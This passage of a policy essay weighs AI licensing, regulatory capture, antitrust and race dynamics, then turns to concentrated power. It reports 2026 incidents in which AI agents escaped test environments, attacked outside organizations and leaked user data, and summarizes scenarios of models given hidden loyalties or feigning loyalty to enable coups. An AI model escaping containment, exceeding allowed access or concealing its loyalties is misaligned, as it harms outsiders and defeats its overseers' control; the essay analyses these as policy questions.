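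Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED was less sure, because building a competitive frontier model now takes billions of dollars and a handful of start-ups have that much. Both could be right, since the exemption protects ordinary start-ups that build on somebody else's model, while the few that might one day challenge Anthropic or OpenAI would have to comply.

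Exempting smaller companies also reduces safety. Under Anthropic's thresholds, a developer with $400 million in revenue and a $900 million research budget could train a model far above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP without any of the duties. Guha and colleagues point out that hardly anyone outside the field had heard of OpenAI before it released ChatGPT, so a company needn't be dominant to release something important. Lawmakers therefore face a tradeoff between sparing small companies and catching every dangerous model.

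### Delay

Waiting for approval costs money even if the application is free. Suppose that a start-up has $60 million in the bank, spends $10 million a month and has one product. A six-month review would bankrupt it, while a giant with a dozen other products would lose some sales. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, warned in August that "a DMV for AI", named after the state offices that license drivers, would create long queues and put the United States at a disadvantage against China. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) describes the argument that followed.

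Drug regulation gives Sacks some support. Guha and colleagues cite a median review time of 2.8 years at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for applications between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 the median for standard applications had fallen to about ten months, though researchers suspected that the agency had sped up partly by accepting weaker evidence. Even ten months would be a long time in AI. Developers also change their models constantly, and a regulator would have to decide which updates need a new license. The FDA has begun to let makers of AI medical devices agree on certain future changes in advance, but this would be harder for a foundation model, which has thousands of uses, than for a device that only reads X-rays.

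A deadline for the regulator would limit the delay. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes an OpenAI proposal under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing office, would have to evaluate models before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead. The institute objects that the check would be only as strong as CAISI's staffing. If the office were understaffed, the deadline that protects start-ups from delay would also let through models that nobody had finished testing. More staff is probably the right answer, since it would help with both the delays and the unfinished testing.

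Licensing delays can also hurt the leading companies. If only the most capable models have to wait for approval, the companies that build them lose time while their competitors catch up. Amodei said in August that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. A licensing queue would have that effect if it covered only frontier models, but it would favor the largest companies if it covered every model.

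### Official discretion

Wheeler saw established companies gain influence over the system that licensed them at the FCC, which oversees more than three million licenses to use the airwaves. Broadcasters received their licenses on the understanding that they would offer diverse voices and serve the public. Over the years, the industry persuaded the government to weaken or drop many of those duties, and broadcasters kept their licenses. In his experience, the system was "anti-competitive because only the chosen could participate".

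Wheeler's experience is only partly relevant to AI. Two stations can't broadcast on the same frequency in the same town, so broadcasting licenses have to exclude some applicants. Guha and colleagues distinguish licenses that ration something scarce from licenses that set a minimum standard, as a medical license does. An AI license could set a minimum standard without limiting how many developers pass. Sacks's comparison to the DMV works against him here, because the DMV, though slow and unpopular, licenses nearly everyone who passes the test and isn't generally thought to protect established drivers from new ones.

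The American government has already exercised discretion over AI models without clear criteria. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models. Four members of Congress, two from each party, then asked the department what legal authority and technical evidence it had relied on and what Anthropic would have to do to restore access (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026). In August, five Democratic senators, including Schiff, asked the administration about its unpredictable decisions and unclear standards (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

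Anthropic, the company that suffered in June, was one of the largest developers, so official discretion doesn't reliably protect incumbents. But with revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year by August, Anthropic could withstand the disruption, while a start-up that lost its only model for a few weeks might not have survived. The episode also means that licensing should be compared with the administration's current approach, which Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect make formal. If officials can already hold up a model without a licensing law, a law with published criteria and a right of appeal might leave them less room for favoritism.

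Under Anthropic's framework, an agency might have to go to court before penalizing anyone, might be able to act only on a fixed list of violations, and would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard. These protections are sensible, but a company with a large legal department would find them easier to use.

### Open weights

An approval requirement is hard to apply to models with open weights. Once a developer publishes the weights, other people have copies, so the developer can no longer withdraw the model, fix it or restrict who uses it, as it could if it kept the model on its own servers. Anthropic's framework would let an agency, in extreme cases, require a developer to restrict access to a model already in use, but that order would achieve very little with an open model. A cautious regulator might therefore refuse to approve capable open models at all.

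Losing open models would remove one of the main sources of competition. Miller predicts that businesses which now run them would have to buy access from a company such as Anthropic. Wheeler calls open-source AI a "workaround" to the dominance of the big developers. Openness can also help safety, because outsiders can examine a model and find problems that its developer missed. Kapoor and Narayanan base much of their case on this point, citing decades of experience in computer security.

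The size exemptions don't fully deal with this problem. A small developer's open model would be exempt, but an open model at the frontier needs so much compute that its developer would probably be over the threshold. Amodei says he wants to "leave room for open-weights models" and to address their particular risks. He adds that open models only partly solve the problem of concentration, because they still need compute. But a customer with an open model can at least choose among cloud providers, whereas a customer who wants Claude has to pay Anthropic whichever cloud it runs on.

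The damage from exclusion would depend on how broad the regulator's rule was. A ban on open models that give real help with biological weapons might cover a few releases a year, but a rule that treated models as suspect simply for being open would cover every open release.

### Who has the expertise

Licensing requires someone to decide which models are safe, and the people who know most about frontier models tend to work for the companies that make them. *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, available on the website of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cites the institute's Adam Thierer, who observes that established AI companies often write the rules that govern them. Lawmakers worry about AI but don't understand it well, so they turn to the industry for help. Guha and colleagues doubt that the government could hire and keep enough technical staff to write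 criteria, review applications and revoke licenses. As an example of the result, they cite medicine, where lobbying by doctors' groups is associated with more licensing.

Even an honest company can gain an advantage by helping to write a licensing test. The test will probably measure dangers its engineers have already thought about, using methods they already have. A rival with a different approach to safety then has to retrain its staff or argue with the regulator.

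Anthropic acknowledges that a mature industry of independent evaluators doesn't yet exist. Its framework proposes paying evaluators from a common fund, having the government rate them, and assigning the best ones to developers at random in important cases, so that a developer can't choose a lenient one. Anthropic also hopes that a government agency will eventually be able to do all the evaluation itself. These proposals would weaken the incumbents' hold on testing, but Anthropic is itself an incumbent with an interest in how the rules are written.

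### The same premise, opposite policies

Andreessen and Sacks have little in common politically with the AI Now Institute, but they all believe that the largest companies can use a safety regulator to protect themselves from competition. Sacks's remark that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize" is one that an antimonopoly advocate could make.

The free-market and antimonopoly sides disagree about how to prevent regulatory capture. The free-market side wants the government to stay out, so that there is no regulator to capture. The antimonopoly side wants a government strong enough to resist the companies. Public Citizen, which contributed to the AI Now Institute's 2025 report, signed a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The signatories, who also included Demand Progress Action and Economic Security Project Action, warned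 of catastrophic and possibly existential risks. They asked for mandatory independent audits and binding safety standards set by "the government, not AI companies". Because of the danger of capture, they wanted to take the drafting of rules away from the companies rather than abandon regulation.

Some antimonopoly proposals even use licenses. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham's 2023 bill for a digital consumer protection commission would have required a license only from dominant platforms, those above certain thresholds for users and sales. Such a license can't exclude start-ups, because they don't need one. Guha and colleagues criticize this approach because it would let a small company release a dangerous model without a license.

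The free-market policy of having no safety rules would remove one barrier for start-ups, but they would still have to find the money for chips and cloud computing, which may be larger barriers. *The political economy of artificial intelligence* itself begins with a few firms' control of compute and data. The antimonopoly side has to explain why companies would capture a safety agency but not a competition agency or a utility regulator. Stigler's theory was largely about utility-type regulators, the kind Narechania and Sitaraman want more of.

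### Whether the sponsor's motive matters

Critics often allege regulatory capture simply because Anthropic or OpenAI would profit from a rule. Sacks accuses Amodei of using fear to obtain regulation that only Anthropic can easily comply with. Even if that were true, it wouldn't show that the rule was bad. In Yandle's story, bootleggers gained from the ban on Sunday liquor sales, but people may also have drunk less on Sundays. The law's value depended on how much less they drank and how much the bootleggers sold. If having a financial interest were enough to refute a proposal, it would also refute Andreessen's, since he invests in start-ups that strict rules might hurt.

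Schiff has said he is glad that the biggest AI companies are "clamoring for regulation". That seems a little too relaxed, because a company's support is a good reason to read the draft closely, particularly the parts about who needs approval, who writes the tests and who can appeal. Stigler's theory predicts that companies will favor rules that cost their rivals more than themselves, and a reader can check the draft for such rules. Anthropic's thresholds would do little to crush start-ups, since most would be exempt. They might still help Anthropic against other large developers that have done less testing and would have to catch up. A law with that effect might also be good, since it would make careless developers spend more on safety.

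Kahn defends regulation more generally by pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its rules on food and labor. Chains probably find the rules easier to follow, but diners still have plenty of choice. Safety rules and competition can therefore exist together, but we can't infer from restaurants how much competition such rules would leave in frontier AI, where entry costs billions of dollars even without regulation.

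### Unenforceable and stifling at once

Kapoor and Narayanan argued that licensing could not be enforced and that it would concentrate the market. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who takes the risk of extinction seriously, noted that critics often make these two claims together. He said it is hard for both to be true, because a rule either stops people from building models or it doesn't. He allowed one exception, in which a rule hurts other developers but not enough to achieve its purpose. He also complained that worries about concentration and security flaws don't answer the argument about extinction.

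The argument that licensing would be hard to enforce rests on falling training costs. Kapoor and Narayanan noted that training an image classifier to a fixed standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019, with the cost halving about every 15 months. They estimated that Falcon, one of the best open models of 2023, cost less than $1 million to train. It used 384 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours, at cloud prices starting at $1.44 an hour. If costs keep falling like that, a licensing threshold that covers a dangerous model today will miss an equally dangerous one in a few years. They thought licensing might delay the problem by a few years at most, and only with very intrusive surveillance of data centers.

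The best answer to Mowshowitz is that the two claims concern different people. A licensing requirement deters anyone who wants to run a legal business, but it may not deter a criminal, a careless hobbyist or a developer in another country. FCC licensing gave broadcasters something close to local monopolies, yet under Wheeler the agency was still shutting down pirate stations, including one that consisted of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. These stations were a nuisance to the FCC but did not seriously compete with the licensed broadcasters.

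An AI licensing rule could likewise fail to stop a dangerous developer and still protect licensed firms from law-abiding rivals. One unlicensed developer might be enough to cause a catastrophe. But unlicensed developers would have to win a large part of the market to keep prices down, and hospitals and banks are unlikely to buy from a supplier that is breaking the law. Steven Koonin of the Hoover Institution gives another reason to expect this result. He argues that no country acting alone can limit which AI capabilities exist. American start-ups would need licenses, while foreign laboratories could carry on without them.

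This answer is strongest if dangerous models become cheap to build. As long as a frontier model requires a vast data center, an unlicensed developer would be hard to hide, at least in a country that enforces the rule, so licensing could slow dangerous development there even while it protected the leading firms. The critics' case is also weaker if Americans can legally use foreign models, because the licensed companies would still face competition. Licensing could give those companies the market to themselves only if the government also banned the imports.

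## The reply that loss of control is a separate danger and competition can worsen it

People who fear loss of control can accept nearly everything the antimonopoly camp says about corporate power and still reject its priorities. They argue that an AI system nobody can correct is dangerous whoever owns it, so splitting the industry among more owners would not remove the danger. They add that having more owners could increase the danger, because developers who fear being overtaken have a reason to spend less time on safety.

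### Ownership and control

Antitrust law affects AI systems only through the companies that own them. If a court splits a developer in two, each half can set its own prices, answer to its own shareholders and give its models orders. But a system that ignored its old owner's orders would ignore a new owner's too. A well-meaning cooperative that trained such a system would have no more control over it than Microsoft would.

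The number of developers matters too. Suppose, for illustration, that each frontier developer has an independent 1 percent chance per year of permanently losing control of a system. With five developers, the yearly chance that at least one loses control is 1 − 0.99<sup>5</sup>, or 4.9 percent, and with ten it is 9.6 percent. For five developers to be as safe together as one, each would have to cut its own risk to about 0.2 percent. The combined risk would be lower if the developers used such similar methods that they tended to fail together, but it could never be lower than the risk from one of them alone. Someone who wants to break up the industry to make AI safer therefore has to show that competition would make each developer safer, perhaps several times safer.

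The AI Now Institute's warning about single points of failure applies to harms limited to a product's customers, but strict loss of control would also hurt people who had never used the product. Economists call harm to outsiders a negative externality. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as the driver. Companies tend to spend too little on preventing such harm because pedestrians can't punish a carmaker by buying a different car.

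### The race model

Competition might also raise each developer's own risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, uses a small mathematical model to show how this could happen.

Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended. The other teams' precautions make no difference to the outcome, because only the winner's AI counts.

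A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". At *e* = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

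Suppose two full rivals know each other's capabilities, which are 0.9 for the leader and 0.7 for the runner-up. The runner-up gets nothing if the leader wins, whether or not the leader's AI works, so it will give up all its precautions for even a small chance of winning, which gives it a score of 0.7. To stay ahead, the leader can keep a safety level of only about 0.2, because 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The leader wins, but with an 80 percent chance of disaster. If the runner-up's capability were 0.4, the leader's 0.5 lead would let it keep a safety level of about 0.5, which still means a 50 percent chance of disaster. The leader can keep complete safety only with a lead of at least 1.

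When enmity is weaker, the same lead allows the winner to be safer. The winner's safety is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so at *e* = 0.5 a lead of 0.2 supports a safety level of 0.4. The runner-up now gets half a point if the leader's AI succeeds, which is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to it on average. It would gain nothing by overtaking the leader, because it would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, and winning would then be worth slightly less than 0.2.

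### More teams and more information

When teams know each other's capabilities, adding teams raises the risk of disaster by shrinking the leader's lead. If capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two teams is one third with two teams and one sixth with five. Among full rivals, the chance of disaster rises from 67 percent with two teams to 83 percent with five.

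The effect also depends on how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. The model represents this with *µ*, the highest capability a team can have. At *µ* = 1, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest. At *µ* = 5, it helps only a fifth as much as that increase in capability. The table gives the chance of disaster when enmity is 0.5, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

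| What each team knows | *µ* = 1, two teams | *µ* = 1, five teams | *µ* = 5, two teams | *µ* = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

More teams usually means more danger, but there are two exceptions at *µ* = 5. Teams that know nobody's capability take full precautions whether there are two or five, because cutting corners gains them too little. Teams that know only their own capability are safer in a group of five than in a pair, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At this level of enmity, five such teams become safer than two once *µ* passes about 3.8. For full rivals, the threshold is about 7.3.

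In this model, the risk is never higher when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities, and it is usually much lower, because a team that knows it is weak also knows that it has to gamble. If teams that know their own capabilities also learn their rivals', the risk for two teams falls from 56 to 42 percent when *µ* is 1, but rises from 3.0 to 9.7 percent when *µ* is 5. A rule that made developers publish their progress could therefore make a race more dangerous, even though disclosure rules look like the mildest kind of catastrophic-risk policy. A duty to report safety incidents would reveal less about who is ahead.

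Today's frontier developers sell access to their models, so rivals can test them and see roughly how their own compare. The industry is therefore closer to the bottom row, where extra teams always add risk, although developers know less about each other's unreleased models.

Reducing enmity between teams can make the race safer, as can reducing their number. At *µ* = 1, when every team's capability is known, halving the enmity among five full rivals lowers the chance of disaster from 83 to 67 percent, about as much as removing three of them. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries, merging into joint projects and agreeing on common aims. Some of these steps could put American companies in conflict with antitrust law.

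These percentages are not forecasts. The model has one race, one winner and one chance of disaster, and leaves out customers, courts and regulators. It also assumes a full rival is indifferent between losing the race and a catastrophe that might kill its own staff, which is hard to believe of most companies. A less extreme version would produce lower percentages, but a small lead would still leave less room for precautions than a large one.

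### Safety as a collective-action problem

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, add the customers, courts and regulators that the race model leaves out. In most industries, a company that sells unsafe products loses buyers, gets sued or faces penalties from regulators. They argue that these pressures are weaker in AI because buyers can't judge how safe a complex model is, and the developer may not know either. Many of the people harmed would not be customers, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company or insurer could pay.

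Competition makes the danger worse. A company that cuts its safety work gains on its rivals, and they cut theirs to catch up. They may all end up in about the same positions as before, but with riskier systems. Askell and colleagues call this a collective-action problem, in which every company would be better off if all of them were careful, but each expects to gain by being less careful.

A price war has the same structure. Each company would prefer that prices stay high, but each gains by undercutting the others. Antitrust law protects price competition because customers benefit from it, but they don't benefit when companies compete by cutting safety. Someone can therefore support strict antitrust enforcement in general and still worry about this kind of rivalry between AI developers.

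Drug companies are also in a hurry to reach the market, but they don't usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the likeliest reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure have raised the "bottom" to a level most people accept. If they are right, the problem is competition without an adequate minimum level of safety, and a market with many developers could be reasonably safe if that minimum were high enough. Antimonopoly advocates who want AI companies to prove their products safe, as drug companies do, could accept this, but it would be harder for those who hope competition alone will provide safety.

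They list five conditions that make it easier for companies to keep up their safety work together: the companies trust each other, they gain a lot if everyone cooperates, a company that stays careful while others cheat doesn't lose too much, a cheater doesn't gain too much, and everyone suffers badly if cooperation generally fails. The number of companies isn't on the list, though trust is presumably harder to maintain among twenty companies than among three. Cooperation here means keeping up an acceptable level of safety work, so the companies can still compete over research and products.

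Some research casts doubt on the assumption that companies benefit from moving fast. Companies that enter a market late can copy the leader's work and learn from its mistakes, and Askell and colleagues cite studies which found that this often outweighs the advantage of being first. They present their own analysis as a pessimistic case in which being first is at least moderately valuable. AI development may also have no end point. In models of endless research races, one company tends to get further ahead of the rest, and a larger lead gives it less reason to trade safety for speed.

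That seems to favor a dominant company, but they also note that a company able to keep out every future rival would probably feel less market pressure to be responsible. How safely it acted would depend more on its own good intentions and on the government. This is the best support their work offers the antimonopoly camp.

In the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, Robert de Neufville summarizes a broader review of collective action that he wrote with Seth Baum. They point out that a race could also bring useful kinds of AI sooner, so slowing one down has a downside. They group the possible solutions into government regulation, private markets and self-organization by the people involved. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI now calls for collective action among the leading developers, combined with government measures that change their incentives.

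### The containment incidents of 2026

When Whittaker dismissed fears of rogue AI in 2023, no AI agent was known to have broken out of a developer's test environment and attacked another company. That changed in July 2026. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that thousands of OpenAI's agents got out of a closed test environment, and hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered the attack on July 20 and shut them down.

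Anthropic then looked through 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models had reached the internet and broken into the systems of three organizations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models were doing an exercise in breaking into simulated systems. They had been told they had no internet access, but a setup error had given it to them, and for most of each run they treated the real targets as part of the exercise. An older model continued after recognizing that a target was real, while the newest one stopped.

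*Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that Anthropic had found a fourth case by September. *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026) covered further disclosures in October. OpenAI acknowledged dozens more unauthorized actions, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia. In some cases, its agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images.

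OpenAI stopped training for two weeks in late July to improve its security. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described new safeguards. The company was also worried by early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. On September 20, another agent under test got past the restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models again, until October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

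After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein wrote that they didn't establish an industry pattern but did show that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". That was a fair reading in the summer, and the case for a pattern is stronger now. Systems have acted outside the limits their developers set and have done damage to outsiders. The two companies have different owners and governance, which fits the view that the problem doesn't depend on who is in charge. But both companies are large, so the incidents don't show whether small developers do better or worse, though a small developer might not have the staff to search 141,006 runs.

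Anthropic didn't find its earliest incident, which dated from April, until late July, and the two affected organizations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. Whittaker is partly right that people can unplug the servers, since OpenAI did stop its agents, but a company can do that only once it knows something is wrong.

These incidents fall far short of human extinction. On the scale that Stix and colleagues propose, most look like "deviation", the mildest degree. Anthropic saw no sign that a model was pursuing its own goal, reported that none had copied itself elsewhere, and considered its three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. The company has an obvious interest in that interpretation, but its account of the setup error makes the interpretation plausible. OpenAI's case is more worrying because its agents got around controls meant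 to contain them. Both companies were testing models with reduced safeguards, so the incidents are better evidence about what happens inside laboratories than about products on sale.

To cause a catastrophe, a system would also have to avoid detection or resist being shut down, and be able to do mass harm before anyone stopped it. The incidents are a good reason to raise one's estimate of *p*, the probability of strict loss of control, but they can't be used to calculate it. Skeptics can still call extinction speculative, but agents have already escaped a developer's control for a time.

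The pauses are mixed evidence about race dynamics. OpenAI twice stopped its most important work during fierce competition, though no law required it to, which a simple race model would not predict. But it did so only after something had gone wrong, and neither pause lasted longer than two weeks. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported that by September the company also wanted the whole race to slow down. It would have less need to ask for that if it could safely slow down alone.

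### The antimonopoly answer

The antimonopoly camp can answer that the race is already happening in a concentrated industry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes this case in response to Amodei's essay calling for slower AI development. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but he describes the racers as a handful of unrestrained companies in an "outright race to win market share and attract investor cash". He believes Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

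Karpf is right that having few companies hasn't produced caution, and the race model supports this. In the model, two full rivals with nearly equal capabilities take almost no precautions. An industry with three or four leading developers therefore gets little safety from being concentrated, and defenders of the giants can't use the model to claim otherwise. But ten developers wouldn't necessarily be more careful. They would also want investors and customers, and the front-runner would probably have a smaller lead.

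His point about investors suggests a better argument. Companies race partly because the winner could hold a market for years, and Karpf notes that Anthropic was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. If competition law made it harder for the winner to lock in customers or shut out rivals, companies would lose less by coming second. In the model, this lowers enmity, which reduces the danger even if the number of teams stays the same. An antitrust policy could therefore make the race safer even if it increased the number of teams, provided that it reduced the advantage of winning enough.

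How far this works depends on what the companies are racing for. Competition law can limit the profits from a better chatbot, but it would do much less about a system years ahead of everyone else's in hacking. Askell and colleagues give such a system as an example of an advantage that could matter more than what customers think. A developer that expected such a lead would have a reason to hurry however competitive the chatbot market was, and so would a government that feared another country would get there first.

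Karpf wants the government to set and enforce the rules, and he doesn't rely on more competition. He cites Khan's view that the FTC could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. His main objection is to Amodei's plan for outside evaluators working inside the companies. He argues that bank supervisors can do that job because the law puts them there and they are backed by heavy fines, whereas evaluators paid a fifth as much as the engineers beside them would eventually apply for jobs at the company. He compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in fraud. A safety researcher could accept all of this, because it is an argument for stronger inspectors, and inspectors with legal powers could check a frontier model for loss of control regardless of how many developers the industry had.

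## The view that concentrated power is itself a catastrophic risk

Even if a frontier model obeys its developer perfectly, there may be reason to worry about who gives it orders. Some AI safety researchers think a small group could use obedient AI to take over a country and keep control permanently. If they are right, concentrated power is a catastrophic risk, as rogue AI is, and it makes little sense to choose between them.

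This view changes how the two dangers compare. The antimonopoly camp mostly describes harm that companies are already doing, whereas a permanent dictatorship, like strict loss of control, may never happen. For someone who considers such a dictatorship half as bad as human extinction, it is the greater danger only if it is more than twice as likely as extinction by rogue AI.

### How AI could make a coup easier

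*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from Forethought, which studies advanced AI, begins with why coups are difficult. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. In 1973, senior Justice Department officials left office rather than fire the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but few were in stable democracies.

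Sufficiently advanced AI could do these people's jobs. An AI system can work all 8,760 hours in a year, while the average American works about 1,800. A million copies working at human speed would therefore put in as many hours as 4.9 million people, and about four million copies would put in as many as everyone who works in research and development worldwide. Forethought expects an AI company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies by 2030, if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain. A leader with that workforce would need far fewer people's consent, and a general strike would no longer stop the economy.

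The AI would also have to be loyal to one person or a small group. This could happen openly. Forethought imagines an army that rushes to buy robot soldiers because of a foreign threat. The head of state insists that they obey him, and the developers train them to follow both the law and his orders without settling which comes first. In some situations, the robots would carry out an illegal order.

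AI systems could also be loyal to one person in secret. A chief executive could tell the AI systems that do his company's research to give the next generation of models a hidden loyalty to him. Those models would pass it on to their successors, and the company would eventually supply models with this loyalty to the government and the army. Forethought judged in 2025 that doing this unnoticed would be very hard because it took so much technical work, but would become easier once AI did that work. Researchers had already trained models to hide their aims, though the deception was basic. Methods for detecting hidden loyalties should improve too, but outside auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting.

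Finally, a few people could have the best models to themselves. A chief executive might restrict access on security grounds, or a government might merge the country's AI projects into one and limit access to a few officials. They could use the models to plan strategy, design weapons or hack into the army's systems. They might not need most of the army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the government tries to break up an AI company because of its monopoly power, but the chief executive has his robots build an army of tiny drones, and antitrust action can no longer stop him.

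Making AI reliably obedient wouldn't prevent people from using it to seize power, and it might help them. Unreliable AI wouldn't prevent a takeover either, because someone could seize power with AI that only pretended to be loyal and then lose that power to the AI.

The argument explains how a coup could happen better than it explains how likely one is. It depends on AI outperforming the best human experts in several fields and, in the scenarios with robot soldiers, on armed forces being willing to use AI. It is also strongest if one project is far ahead of the rest, because when several are close together, they can check one another's models and governments can buy from more than one. Forethought considers the risk serious even with several companies, but significantly higher with a single project.

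### Losing power to nobody in particular

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a catastrophe that nobody plans. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because both need human work to function. Employers pay wages because they need workers, who then spend the money on things they want. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives them a reason to educate people and extend their rights. States that rely on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them.

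AI could end this dependence. A company that insisted on human managers would lose business to a competitor whose AI made faster and better decisions, and a country that kept humans in charge of its defense would fear falling behind. Each would hand over a little more control, for ordinary reasons, until people had little influence left. In the milder version, people stay rich but decide very little. In the worse one, people can't afford necessities because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy.

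Even the owners of AI companies might lose their power. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, which was rich when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. It would also not be enough for governments to tax AI and share out the money, because people would then rely on income from a state that no longer needed them.

The prediction assumes that progress in AI will be uninterrupted, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out. If progress stopped while companies and governments still needed people for many jobs, those people would keep much of their bargaining power.

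### Concentrated markets and concentrated control

The HHI measures how firms divide a market, not how many people control each firm. Control is concentrated when a few people can decide what a company or government does, and this can happen with or without a concentrated market. Ten AI companies of equal size would have a low HHI even if each belonged to a single founder and was staffed by obedient AI. A monopoly has the highest possible HHI, though its board, its employees and several regulators might all be able to stop its chief executive.

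Investors who bought shares in Anthropic's initial public offering got very little say in the company. On November 20, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had completed the offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, worth about $93.5 billion. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the offering documents, which state that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" that comes to a vote.

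A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single special share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, however many other shares Anthropic issues. The main exception is the election of the board, where the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors. The trust has five seats, one of them vacant, and its trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve.

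The founders also own about 240 million ordinary shares each, or roughly a tenth of the company in total. All seven have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would leave them with about 2 percent of the company but still 50.1 percent of the vote.

The founders' control has some limits. If most of them can't agree, the special share follows the public shareholders' vote, and it disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust is a further check, but outsiders can't tell how strong it is. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) notes in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust's governing agreement isn't public, and presumes that a large enough majority of shareholders could dissolve the trust.

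None of this affects Anthropic's market share, so it doesn't affect the HHI. If the founders gave their votes to the public, every measure of concentration in the AI market would stay the same. Section 2 of the Sherman Act wouldn't apply either, because seven people can control a company without excluding any rival. The Clayton Act generally stops one person from sitting on the boards of two competing companies, but it doesn't limit that person's power inside one of them. Antitrust law also doesn't cover a president's control of an army.

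The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that the purpose of the founders' extra votes was to help protect them from shareholder pressure. Karpf complains that AI companies race partly to attract investors' money. Founders whom investors can't outvote would find it easier to slow down, but also easier to ignore investors who wanted them to be more careful.

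Special voting shares are also common. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock. Votes are only a rough guide to the control that worries Forethought, which depends on who can give orders to the most capable models and switch off their safeguards. A chief executive with no shares might have that control, while a founder with half the votes might not if the company's security system required several people's approval.

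Amazon and Google have little formal control over Anthropic because their shares carry almost no votes. As cloud providers, however, they can have the sort of influence over a developer that antimonopoly writers look for.

### How the three accounts differ

| | Antimonopoly camp | Forethought | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mechanism** | A few companies control the inputs to AI and use them against rivals, workers and lawmakers | A few people command AI that replaces soldiers, officials and staff | Companies and states compete to replace people and then need them less |
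| **Timescale** | Already under way | Sudden, once AI surpasses the best experts in areas such as weapons design and hacking | Gradual, with no decisive event |
| **Remedies** | Antitrust, utility-style regulation, public alternatives | Rules for what AI may do, audits for secret loyalties, shared access to the best models | Measuring human influence, limiting AI's role, taxing its revenue, stronger democratic processes |

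Antimonopoly writers and Forethought disagree most about government. Antimonopoly writers want a state strong enough to restrain the companies, and some want it to own AI developers. Forethought counts heads of state and military officials among the people most likely to stage a coup. It has little reason to object to one public developer among several, but it advises against a single national project unless other risks make one necessary.

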